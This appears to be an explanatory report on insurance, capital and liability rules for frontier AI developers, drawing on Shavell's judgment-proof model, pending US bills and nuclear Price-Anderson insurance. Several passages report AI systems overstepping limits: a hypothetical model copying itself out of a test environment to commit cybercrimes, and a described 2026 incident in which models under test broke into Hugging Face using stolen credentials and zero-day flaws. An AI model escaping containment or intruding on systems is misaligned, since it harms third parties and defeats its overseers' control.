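# Capital, insurance and financial responsibility requirements for frontier AI developers

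## Why a developer might be made to show it can pay

A financial responsibility requirement obliges a firm to prove in advance, through insurance, capital, a bond or a guarantee, that it can pay for harm it causes. Governments have long set such requirements for ordinary dangerous activities. Most American states require drivers to carry liability insurance, and many require employers to insure against injuries to their workers. Hazardous waste haulers, builders and banks face similar rules. In recent years, legal scholars have proposed extending these requirements to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their main reason is that one accident with such a model could cost more than its developer owns.

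A firm can show it can pay in several ways. With liability insurance, an insurer collects a premium and promises to pay the firm's victims up to a set limit. Capital is the part of a firm's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. A capital rule requires the firm to keep a minimum amount of it, as banks must. With a surety bond, a third party promises to pay the state if the firm fails to meet an obligation, and the firm must then repay the third party. A guarantee is a similar promise from another company, usually the firm's parent, backed by that company's own assets.

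Most of the statutes that the Harvard economist Shavell (2005) examined in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* set a single required sum, which a party can meet with insurance, its own assets or a mix of the two.

### The judgment-proof problem

The case for such rules starts from limited liability. Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares and, with rare exceptions, nothing more. If a company's assets don't cover the damages it owes, a court generally cannot collect the rest from its shareholders. This lets strangers pool their money in risky ventures, but it also limits what an accident can cost the people who decide how careful the company will be. Victims bear any loss above that limit.

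*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes how a party behaves when it can lose no more than it owns. The paper calls a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay a court award in full, even if it has some assets. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings a $100,000 judgment exactly like one that brings a $30,000 judgment, because they lose $30,000 either way.

The model needs four quantities. Let H be the harm an accident would do, A the firm's assets, x its spending on care, and p(x) the probability of an accident. That probability falls as x rises, but each further dollar achieves less than the one before. Society does best when the firm chooses the x that minimizes

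x + p(x)·H

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. The firm cannot pay out more than it has. Under strict liability, meaning liability for harm caused whether or not the defendant was careless, it therefore minimizes

x + p(x)·min(A, H)

where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two amounts. From society's point of view the firm should keep spending until the last dollar removes just one dollar of expected harm, or −p′(x)·H = 1. The firm itself stops where −p′(x)·A = 1. If its assets are a tenth of the possible harm, it stops at a point where another dollar of care would still have prevented ten dollars of expected harm.

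For example, a developer might have assets of $1 billion and face a 2% chance each year that its model causes $10 billion of harm. A precaution costing $20 million a year, such as a longer period of testing, would cut that chance to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $200 million to $100 million a year, so the precaution would be worth its cost to society. But because the developer can pay no more than its $1 billion in assets, its own expected payment would fall only from $20 million to $10 million. That saving is less than the cost of the precaution, so the developer would decline to take it.

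Now suppose the law requires $3 billion to be available to victims, and the developer buys about $2 billion of insurance to add to its own assets. Suppose too that the insurer can see whether the developer takes the precaution and prices the policy accordingly. Taking it lowers the premium by about $20 million and the expected loss of the developer's own money by about $10 million. The combined gain of $30 million exceeds the cost, so the developer takes the precaution, even though the required sum is less than a third of the harm. Any sum above $2 billion would have been enough for this precaution, since one percentage point of $2 billion is $20 million, which is what the precaution costs. But a partial requirement secures only the cheaper precautions. One costing $90 million would also be worth taking from society's point of view, but the developer would not buy it until the recoverable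 sum passed $9 billion.

### When the insurer cannot see

All of this depends on how well the insurer can observe the developer's conduct. An insurer that cannot tell careful customers from careless ones will charge both the same, and customers will then take less care because someone else bears the loss, a problem known as moral hazard. How much less care they take depends on how much of the possible loss the policy covers.

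With $2 billion of cover and a flat premium of about $40 million, the developer in the example still loses everything it has left if the accident happens, because the harm far exceeds the policy and its assets combined. It now has $960 million to lose instead of $1 billion, so the precaution is worth $9.6 million to it instead of $10 million, and it still declines the precaution. Shavell attributes this slightly weaker incentive to the premium, because paying it leaves the firm with less to lose.

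If the developer insures the full $10 billion, it pays a $200 million premium whatever it does, and an accident costs it nothing more. The precaution therefore saves it nothing, and it would refuse even a $5 million precaution that it would have bought without insurance.

| Arrangement | Value to the developer of cutting the risk from 2% to 1% | Does it buy the $20 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|
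| Developer could pay the whole $10 billion itself | $100 million | Yes |
| $1 billion of assets, no insurance | $10 million | No |
| $3 billion recoverable, premium follows conduct | $30 million | Yes |
| $3 billion recoverable, flat premium | $9.6 million | No |
| $10 billion of insurance, flat premium | Nothing | No |

Shavell notes that the Soviet Union banned liability insurance outright, apparently because lawmakers feared it would weaken deterrence.

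Even a flat premium does some good, though, because the developer decides not only how much care to take but also whether to run the risky activity at all. The premium can affect that second decision without the insurer monitoring the developer. Suppose the model earns $40 million a year. Without insurance, the developer expects to pay $20 million a year for accidents, so it goes ahead, although the expected harm is $200 million. If $3 billion must be available to cover accidents, the premium and expected losses together come to $60 million, which makes the project unprofitable.

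If the developer instead had to hold $3 billion of its own capital, it would stand to lose all of it, and would buy the precaution even if no insurer were monitoring it. Shavell accordingly finds that compulsory insurance is better than a minimum-asset rule when insurers can observe how much care is taken, and that either may be better when they cannot. The drawback of capital is that the developer has to find another $2 billion, whereas insurance would have cost it tens of millions a year.

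Judgment-proof firms, which cannot pay for all the harm they might cause, tend not to buy insurance voluntarily. A person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium covering losses that would otherwise fall on others. In Shavell's model, a party that dislikes risk will still buy cover once its assets are large enough, but a party indifferent to risk never will if its assets are less than the harm it could cause. Economists usually treat large companies as closer to indifferent, because their shareholders can spread their money over many firms. This is why the proposals refer to compulsory insurance.

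### Whether frontier developers fit the model

The model describes a small company with a dangerous product, but whether it describes the leading AI developers is debatable. Trout (2025), an advocate of compulsory insurance who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, gave reason to doubt it in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Trout asked which AI companies a sudden liability of $20 billion would bankrupt, choosing that figure as roughly the most insurance any single firm can buy. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all absorb it. On figures from the first half of 2025, start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere could not. Anthropic probably could not either, unless its investors put in more money, and OpenAI's position was uncertain. Anthropic and OpenAI have grown a great deal since, so the results for them are out of date.

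Trout also objects to the model itself, which counts only the assets a firm has now, although the owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well. Trout guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, and is surprised to conclude that the race for market share and founders' overconfidence reduce care more than a shortage of assets does.

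The objection is a good one, but it only moves the threshold. For a company's incentives, A is best read as everything its owners stand to lose. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025. Owners with that much at stake have reason to fear a $20 billion judgment, but no more reason to fear a $2 trillion judgment than a $300 billion one. So the judgment-proof argument is strong for small developers and for catastrophes whose damages exceed what any company is worth, but weak for a rich company facing a loss in the tens of billions.

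Fear of losing a high valuation can make a developer's owners more careful. But the valuation may be worth little to victims, because news of an accident may destroy it before anyone collects compensation.

### Compensation, deterrence and screening

Proposals for financial responsibility commonly mix three aims: compensating victims, deterring carelessness, and screening who may operate. The difference between deterring owners and compensating victims matters because a rule that serves one aim can fail another.

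Compensating victims requires money that will still be available after the accident. Victims get the same benefit wherever the money comes from, and whether or not the developer's conduct affected the price of the coverage. A $10 billion policy at a flat premium would serve this purpose very well, although, as the example above showed, it would weaken the developer's incentive to take care. Shavell suspects that the wish to compensate victims explains most of the requirements now in law, but thinks it a weak justification. Courts are an expensive way to move money, and one survey of the American tort system in the early 2000s found that victims received only 42% of what defendants paid. A public fund, or insurance that potential victims buy for themselves, could also compensate them.

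A requirement can deter harm only if the developer's costs change with its behavior. Its value also depends on who is at risk. When a firm endangers only its own customers, and they can judge the danger, they will pay less for a risky product, so the firm already has a reason to make it safer. Shavell concludes that financial responsibility rules tend to do more harm than good in such cases. The argument for them is therefore about harm to outsiders. Trout makes the same distinction for AI. A coding agent that plants a bug in a client's systems injures a customer, who can take its business elsewhere, while a model that copies itself out of a testing environment and commits cybercrimes injures people who never dealt with the developer and had no chance to negotiate a price.

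Screening means keeping out firms whose activity costs more than it is worth. A minimum-asset rule does this crudely, because it sorts firms by wealth. In Shavell's example, an activity has a one in ten chance of causing harm of 100, so its expected harm is 10. People who would gain 15 from the activity ought to take part, and people who would gain only 5 ought not to. To deter the second group, the rule must require assets of at least 50, because anyone with less would expect to pay less than 5 in damages. But the rule then also excludes people who would gain 15 and own less than 50. Requiring insurance of 100 would instead deter those who gain 5, because the premium is 10, while those who gain 15 would still find it worth taking part and could afford the premium if they own at least 10.

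The same reasoning shows why the best asset requirement is always lower than the full harm. A party whose assets fall just short of the harm already behaves almost as it should, so excluding it loses useful activity while preventing very little damage. Shavell adds that firms, unlike most drivers, can borrow against future earnings to pay a premium. If lenders are willing, an insurance requirement need not exclude a worthwhile company merely because it lacks assets, though how such rules have affected small firms in practice is an empirical question.

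Screening may also have to correct for developers' optimism. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024), which takes the nuclear industry's insurance regime as its precedent, argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. An insurance premium replaces a remote and disputed cost with a certain, immediate one, on terms set by someone other than the founder.

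Shavell lists other remedies besides financial responsibility, including direct safety regulation, criminal penalties, and liability for parent companies and others who control the firm. If regulators know that the $20 million precaution is worth taking, they can order it. But a firm that obeys every order still pays nothing for the harm that remains, so regulation alone does little to discourage activities that are not worth their risks. Regulators also can only order precautions they know about. Financial requirements are most useful when the state cannot specify careful conduct in detail but an insurer or the firm can.

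### Proof before operation

An ordinary lawsuit begins after somebody has been hurt. But if a license requires proof of financial responsibility, a firm must show its insurance policy, capital or bond before it may operate, so the authorities find out whether it has the money before anyone is hurt.

The condition also continues to apply after permission is granted, so a firm loses its permission if its insurer cancels or its capital runs down. Shipping shows how much force this can have. Nearly every major oil port requires tankers to have liability insurance against spills, collisions and injuries before they dock. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States and its European allies used this requirement in 2012 to restrict Iranian oil shipments. They cut off access to insurance for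 cargoes of Iranian crude, and most of the world's tankers could no longer carry it.

For AI, the example is both encouraging and worrying. The loss of cover kept most of the world's tankers away from one country's oil without any use of military force. But the reason was foreign policy, and the tankers were no less safe than they had been the month before. If a license requires insurance, whoever controls the supply of insurance can halt the licensed activity for good reasons or bad ones, and if no insurer will write the policy, the requirement amounts to a ban. A license requirement may also apply too late. A tanker's papers are inspected before it does its damage at sea or in port, but Trout's runaway model did its damage during testing, before release, so a license that a developer needs only to sell its model would come too late for that accident.

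### The law in late 2026

As of late 2026, no American law appears to require frontier developers to show they can pay. This is less certain for other countries, partly because the requirement could be in general insurance or company law rather than in a statute about AI.

The American measures mostly require disclosure. California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards against them. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that the law does not focus on liability and limits financial penalties to $1 million. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in spring 2026 that sets up a pilot program of up to five approved private verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire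 Their Own Referees* criticizes that approach because developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. It recommends mandatory insurance instead, which remains a proposal.

In Congress, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would require large frontier developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, with civil penalties if they fail (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). None of these duties requires a developer to show that it could pay a judgment. On October 7, 2026, Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a separate draft, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for catastrophic AI risks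 the same day (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Making it easier to sue would get victims more money only if the developer can pay the judgments.

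## The liability rules that such money would back

Money set aside for victims, whatever the amount, reaches them only if the developer legally owes them something. A liability insurer pays the damages that its customer owes, or a settlement that reflects what a court would probably award. Victims can likewise collect from a surety bond or the firm's own capital only if the firm has an obligation to meet.

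Weak liability rules also weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, a developer with $3 billion available to victims gained about $30 million a year by taking a $20 million precaution, assuming victims won every case. If they win only half, the gain drops to about $15 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so the developer declines it. Victims would have to win more than two-thirds of their cases for the requirement to have its intended effect.

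### What a victim must prove

A person harmed by an AI model can sue in an American court under tort law, the mostly judge-made rules on compensation for injuries. The usual claim is negligence. The victim has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable developer would have been, that this carelessness caused the harm, and that courts award damages for that kind of harm.

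Courts have not yet settled what reasonable care means for a frontier developer. They often start from an industry's normal practice, but they can demand more. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, a developer could be negligent even if it tested its models as thoroughly as its competitors did. The paper argues that voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, therefore already carry some legal weight. A victim can cite them as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

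Product liability focuses more on the product than on the seller's conduct. The victim must show that the product was defective, for instance because its design was unreasonably dangerous or it lacked a necessary warning, and that the defect caused the harm. Courts developed these rules for physical goods and have applied them inconsistently to software. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a suit over a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide, the court ruled that the app could be a product and let the claim proceed (UIC Law Library, *AI as a Product*), though the family still had to prove a defect.

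For both kinds of claim, the developer holds most of the evidence. A court can order the developer to hand over documents, but victims need enough evidence to get to that stage, and then experts who can interpret what they receive. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI laws, calls this an impossible burden for victims, which goes too far given the court's power to order disclosure.

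Under strict liability, the victim would not have to prove that the developer was at fault, but would still have to prove that the model caused the harm and how large the loss was. American courts already apply this rule to a few activities, such as blasting, that remain dangerous even when people do them carefully.

The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most for accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented. Suppose a developer takes every precaution worth its cost but still has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident. The expected harm is $100 million a year. Under negligence, a court that judged the case correctly would award nothing, and the victims would bear the whole loss. Under strict liability, the developer would owe all $10 billion, so it would have much more reason to buy insurance, and its insurer would have to cover much more.

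### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that during internal testing, a combination of its models had attacked the data pipelines of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). FindLaw reported that the models used stolen credentials and "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that had no fix yet, to break in and take what they needed. OpenAI apologized.

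This case is simpler than most because OpenAI both built the models and ran the test, so no customer could share the blame. Hugging Face would still have some trouble with a negligence claim, because it would have to show that OpenAI contained the test less carefully than a reasonable developer would have. The tugboat case would help Hugging Face if better isolation would have been cheap. OpenAI could answer that it could not have foreseen an attack through unknown flaws, or that weak security at Hugging Face contributed.

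In negligence cases between strangers, many American courts refuse to award damages for purely financial losses, such as staff time and lost business, if nobody suffered an injury or property damage. Much of the cost of a computer intrusion is purely financial.

Anti-hacking law has a different gap. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm warned that such laws often require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote for human offenders (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). OpenAI could say it never meant its models to attack anyone. Product liability also fits poorly because it covers products that a maker has put on the market, and this was an internal test.

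Under strict liability, Hugging Face would need to prove only causation and loss. OpenAI has confirmed that its models carried out the attack, so the two companies would argue mainly about the amount of the loss. Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, though he also thought the common law was flexible enough to handle many new situations.

OpenAI could very probably pay for a breach of this size, so a financial responsibility requirement would add little. The requirement would matter more if a small start-up's models had done the same thing to a hospital network.

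### Competing measures

Lawmakers, the Future of Life Institute and Anthropic have proposed very different changes to liability rules. The texts of the FRONTIER Act, the AI LEAD Act, the institute's two model bills and the Illinois bill do not require insurance or proof of solvency. Press accounts of the other three measures mention no such requirement. Bills in Congress lapse unless they pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

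| Measure | Effect on liability | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No new claim against developers; near-immunity for licensed verifiers | Introduced in the House in July 2026; no sign of passage |
| CLAIM Act | Easier suits against developers for harm by AI agents | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | New federal product liability claim | Introduced in the Senate in 2025; no sign of passage |
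| Hawley–Murphy bill | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents | Introduced by October 1, 2026; no sign of passage |
| ARCH Act | Strict liability for catastrophic harm | Model bill for states; no known adoption |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Frontier models count as products | Model bill for states; no known adoption |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Conditional shield for the largest harms | Introduced in February 2026; no sign of passage |
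| Anthropic's draft | No liability provision reported | Presented to lawmakers; apparently not introduced |

Representative Jay Obernolte's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) relies on inspection. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to assess their control of catastrophic risks at least every six months. Violations of the verification rules would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, payable to the government. Developers above a lower size threshold would also have to file a yearly statement before they could operate a frontier model. The statement would list their owners, addresses and contacts but not their assets or insurance, although Congress could easily add a requirement for proof of insurance.

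The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. It exempts laws that apply to everyone, so ordinary negligence and product liability claims would survive. A state license that required proof of insurance would be more likely to be blocked, because the auditing provision covers some requirements that a developer obtain approval before it trains or releases a model, and a court might count such a license among them.

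Trahan is one of the bill's five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Her own Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act deals with harm done by AI agents, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Agents are models that carry out tasks in other computer systems with little supervision.

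The AI LEAD Act (*Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act*) is a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. It would let victims sue in federal court over careless design, poor warnings, a broken warranty or a defect that made an AI system unreasonably dangerous. A developer would be liable for such a defect even if it had taken all possible care. This is a limited form of strict liability, because the victim must still prove the defect. Several of the bill's tests refer to the time of sale or distribution, so they would be hard to apply to an accident during internal testing.

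Another provision is the closest these texts come to a solvency rule. If the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach, the victim can recover from the deployer, the business that uses the system or offers it to others. The deployer can have itself dismissed from the case only if, among other conditions, the developer is able to pay any likely judgment. A hospital choosing a model would therefore have a reason to ask the developer for proof of insurance. Insurers might worry about the bill's timing, though, because according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, it would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm came earlier. Insurers could then face claims that they had not priced into policies already sold.

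Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have also introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents, described in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Hawley had announced that it would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. An ordinary negligence claim could therefore be more useful to a victim like Hugging Face. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 discussion draft goes further. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, it would expose developers to negligence, strict liability and warranty claims.

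The strictest proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act. It would apply to harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, destroys more than $1 billion of property or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove fault or a defect. Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the whole sum, so victims could collect it all from the richest developer, and the developers would have to divide the cost among themselves. The Hugging Face breach would probably be too small to qualify.

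The bill's findings describe harm too large for victims, deployers or downstream providers to absorb or insure against. That is a good reason to make developers prove in advance that they can pay, but the bill does not do so. One clause might prevent them from buying insurance. It voids any contract that makes someone other than a frontier developer "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a frontier developer. The clause is meant to stop developers from shifting liability onto their customers, but read literally, it also covers ordinary liability insurance. A court might well interpret it more narrowly because of its purpose. An explicit exception for insurers would remove the doubt.

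The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* avoids this problem because its version of the clause covers only companies that helped build, distribute or use the model. It would also address the evidence problem by requiring developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years. If a developer failed to produce them, a court could assume they were unfavorable to it. An insurer could use the same records to judge how careful a customer is.

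Anthropic's draft bill focuses on prevention. The government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Developers would have to test their models, publish the results and allow independent evaluators to examine the models.

### Shields and caps

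Illinois's SB 3444, Senator Bill Cunningham's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would reduce developers' liability for "critical harms". These must involve at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. They must also result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct by a largely unsupervised model that would be a crime if a human did it. A developer would not be liable for such harm if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, had followed the protocol, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

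This would create an odd cutoff. If a model hacked a company on its own and caused $900 million of property damage, the victims could sue the developer for negligence, but if the damage were $1.1 billion, a developer that met the conditions would be protected from such a suit. The ARCH Act sets its threshold at almost the same level but increases liability above it.

A shield like this would remove most of the demand for insurance against catastrophes. The earlier example had a 2% yearly chance of a $10 billion accident, so under strict liability the developer would owe an average of $200 million a year. Suppose only one such accident in twenty involved recklessness. With the shield, expected liability would fall to $10 million a year, and the yearly premium on a $2 billion policy would fall from about $40 million to $2 million. The state could still require the policy, but the policy would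 pay victims nothing in nineteen accidents out of twenty.

A cap on damages has a milder effect. If the law limits a developer's liability to $1 billion, the developer has no reason to buy more cover than that. American nuclear law combines a cap with compulsory insurance.

There are two reasonable arguments for such protection. Insurers can price a known maximum loss more easily, and a developer may accept demanding safety standards in exchange for limited liability. Kierans and colleagues take the second argument from nuclear power and suggest that caps could encourage AI labs to document their risks thoroughly. The Illinois bill, however, requires little in return. It lists the topics a safety protocol must cover but sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer could largely write its own conditions for immunity.

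Industry groups also oppose new liability in general. A California law in force since January 2026 stops developers and users from arguing in their defense that an AI acted autonomously. When it was a bill, the trade groups Chamber of Progress and TechNet objected that it was premature and would stifle innovation and increase liability, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The law's effect is fairly modest, since a plaintiff still needs a valid claim.

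The FRONTIER Act's liability shield covers verifiers. A small auditing firm could not survive claims from a billion-dollar accident and might refuse the work without protection. But the protection is very broad. Victims could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence that its willful misconduct caused the harm. A verifier that deliberately hid a flaw could lose its license, but it would owe nothing for destroyed property. By contrast, an insurer that inspected a developer would have its own money at stake.

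### The administration's position

The Trump administration has presented liability as an alternative to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than regulation (Eastland, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026). President Trump has also said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new AI task force told companies to report incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm".

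Legal experts told Eastland that cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak, and that few precedents establish who must pay for harm caused by a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said it was unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm and whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

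The administration's federal framework from earlier in 2026 recommended that developers not be liable when third parties misuse their tools, and that Congress avoid open-ended liability, according to The Fulcrum. OpenAI would still be liable for a test it ran itself, but if a terrorist used a model to make a weapon, there might be nobody able to pay for the harm. Relying on lawsuits instead of rules also makes it more important that developers can pay judgments.

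### Europe's earlier attempt

The European Union came closer to requiring insurance in October 2020, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose strict liability and mandatory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. Parliament's draft limited compensation to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some financial losses. Those limits are far better suited to an accident with a delivery robot than to a catastrophe.

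The Commission chose a narrower plan. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped victims obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's behavior. It left strict liability and compulsory insurance for a later review. The Commission abandoned the directive in early 2025.

### Harm that lawsuits miss

Even generous liability rules would leave some victims with no one to sue. LawAI, a legal research institute, told US senators that existing law will not deter enough malicious and criminal misuse of AI. A criminal who uses a model to attack a company usually cannot pay for the damage, and courts may find that the crime breaks the causal link between the developer and the harm. Kierans and colleagues would keep developers responsible in such cases. They point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders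 they failed to keep out.

Sometimes nobody can trace a harm to the model that contributed to it. A gang might use several models to write malicious software, alter the code and release it two years later. Strict liability would not help the victims, because they would still have to show which model contributed. Record-keeping rules would help only if the victims knew which developer's records to request.

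Harm can also be spread too widely for victims to sue individually. If bad advice from a chatbot costs 50 million people $10 each, the total is $500 million, but no one will go to court over $10. A class action, in which many people sue together, can solve this if the victims' claims are similar enough. Often they are not, because each person asked something different and decided for themselves how to act on the answer.

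Other losses give nobody a legal claim. Roll Call reported that a separate bill on testing advanced AI, from Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, counts significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets among the incidents to guard against. A worker whose employer replaces them with a model generally cannot sue the model's developer, so the developer's insurer would owe that worker nothing.

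## Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

American nuclear law establishes who has to pay for an accident and makes sure that they can. Most of the AI liability proposals would do only the first. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a company that runs a large power reactor must carry insurance and help pay for severe accidents at other companies' reactors. In return, the law limits what the whole industry can owe for one accident.

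### The insurance gap of 1957

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies, but they could not buy enough insurance. Insurers had no accident record from which to calculate a premium, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald et al., 2021), a report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. Insurers also had very few reactors among which to spread a loss that might be larger than any they had ever covered.

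Insurers responded by forming a pool, in which each company took a fixed share of every policy and none had to cover another's default. The pool could offer $60 million per policy, at least four times what insurers had made available to any other American industry. Power companies and equipment makers still told Congress that they would probably stay out of nuclear power unless the law limited their liability.

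Congress added $500 million of government money to the $60 million of insurance and capped total liability for one accident at the combined $560 million (about $5 billion in 2019 prices). It wanted to guarantee victims some money and also to get reactors built.

The government's share was large at first and then shrank. In 1975 Congress made the owners of large reactors promise up to $5 million per reactor toward the cost of an accident at any of them. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in 1982, these promises totaled $400 million. Private insurance had by then grown to $160 million, so the industry could cover the full $560 million itself, and federal coverage of large reactors effectively ended. Congress raised the limit on the industry's contribution to $63 million per reactor in 1988, and it has since risen to about $158 million.

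### The present layers

Each plant site must carry the largest liability policy that private insurers offer on reasonable terms, currently $500 million. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurers. The average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

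If damages exceed $500 million, the owners of all large reactors owe a retrospective premium, a payment that every member of an industry owes only after one of them has a large accident. "Large" means at least 100 megawatts of electrical capacity. As of July 2025, the NRC counted 95 reactors in the scheme, 94 of them operating and one a closed unit that still takes part. Each owes the same amount, up to $158 million per accident, whatever its own safety record:

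95 × $158 million = $15.0 billion

With the $500 million policy, the total is $15.5 billion. If that is not enough, the owners can owe a surcharge of up to 5%, which would raise each reactor's share to as much as $165.9 million and the total to about $16.3 billion.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Primary policy | ANI's member companies and reinsurers | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
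| 5% surcharge | The same owners | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed sum |

Reactor owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, and then no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year. At that rate, the last payment toward the full $158 million per reactor would arrive in the seventh year. The whole industry would pay at most about $2.3 billion a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the annual limit protects reactor owners from a sudden burden but could delay compensation.

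For example, an accident costing $10 billion would exhaust the primary policy and leave reactor owners to pay the other $9.5 billion. They would owe $100 million per reactor, which would take just over four years to collect. Victims would have to wait unless somebody lent against the future payments, and they would depend on the owners staying solvent. As of 2020, ANI would advance only $30 million per accident to cover owners who defaulted, less than a fifth of the maximum an owner can now owe for a single reactor.

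Once payments pass 15% of the available money, a federal court must approve a plan for dividing it. This keeps the earliest claimants from using up money that people with slower-developing illnesses will need. If damages seem likely to exceed the limit, the president must send Congress a plan for full compensation. Congress has committed to considering further relief, but the Act does not specify a source of funding.

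Reactors below 100 megawatts are still under the older arrangement. The operator of such a reactor needs a policy of between $4.5 million and $74 million, depending on the reactor's capacity and the population nearby, and owes no retrospective premium. The government covers damage above the policy up to a total of $560 million, the limit Congress chose in 1957. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a proposed plant with six 77-megawatt reactors. Together they would have as much capacity as a medium-sized conventional reactor, but one policy of up to $74 million would cover all six.

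### One payer, few defenses and a cap

A reactor accident could be the fault of the operator, the designer, a parts supplier or a maintenance contractor. Under ordinary liability law, victims might have to sue all of them, and each would want its own insurance. Price-Anderson instead uses channeling, which places the financial burden of an accident on one party, in this case the operator. The other companies can still be legally responsible, but the operator's policy and the industry's second layer of coverage pay on their behalf.

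Insurers like this arrangement because it limits their exposure. If 50 suppliers each bought $500 million of cover, one accident could trigger all 50 policies, so insurers would offer less on each. With a single policy per site, they can commit most of their capacity to it. Other property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents. The drawback of the arrangement is that a supplier who makes a faulty valve has less to fear from victims' claims, so the operator and the NRC have to check the valve.

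The Act also makes claims from severe accidents easier to prove in court. If the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" (a large release of radiation with substantial damage off site), operators and insurers give up most of their defenses. Victims then have to prove only their injury or property damage, the resulting loss, and that the release caused it, not that anyone was careless. They can sue up to three years after they discover the injury and its cause, however long ago the accident happened.

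This waiver mattered more when Congress introduced it in 1966, because many states did not yet apply strict liability to nuclear accidents. Almost all of them do now. Causation is still hard to prove, because radiation can cause a cancer that appears decades later and looks like any other. Arceneaux and colleagues say research into distinguishing tumors caused by radiation from other tumors is at an early stage.

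### What the scheme has paid

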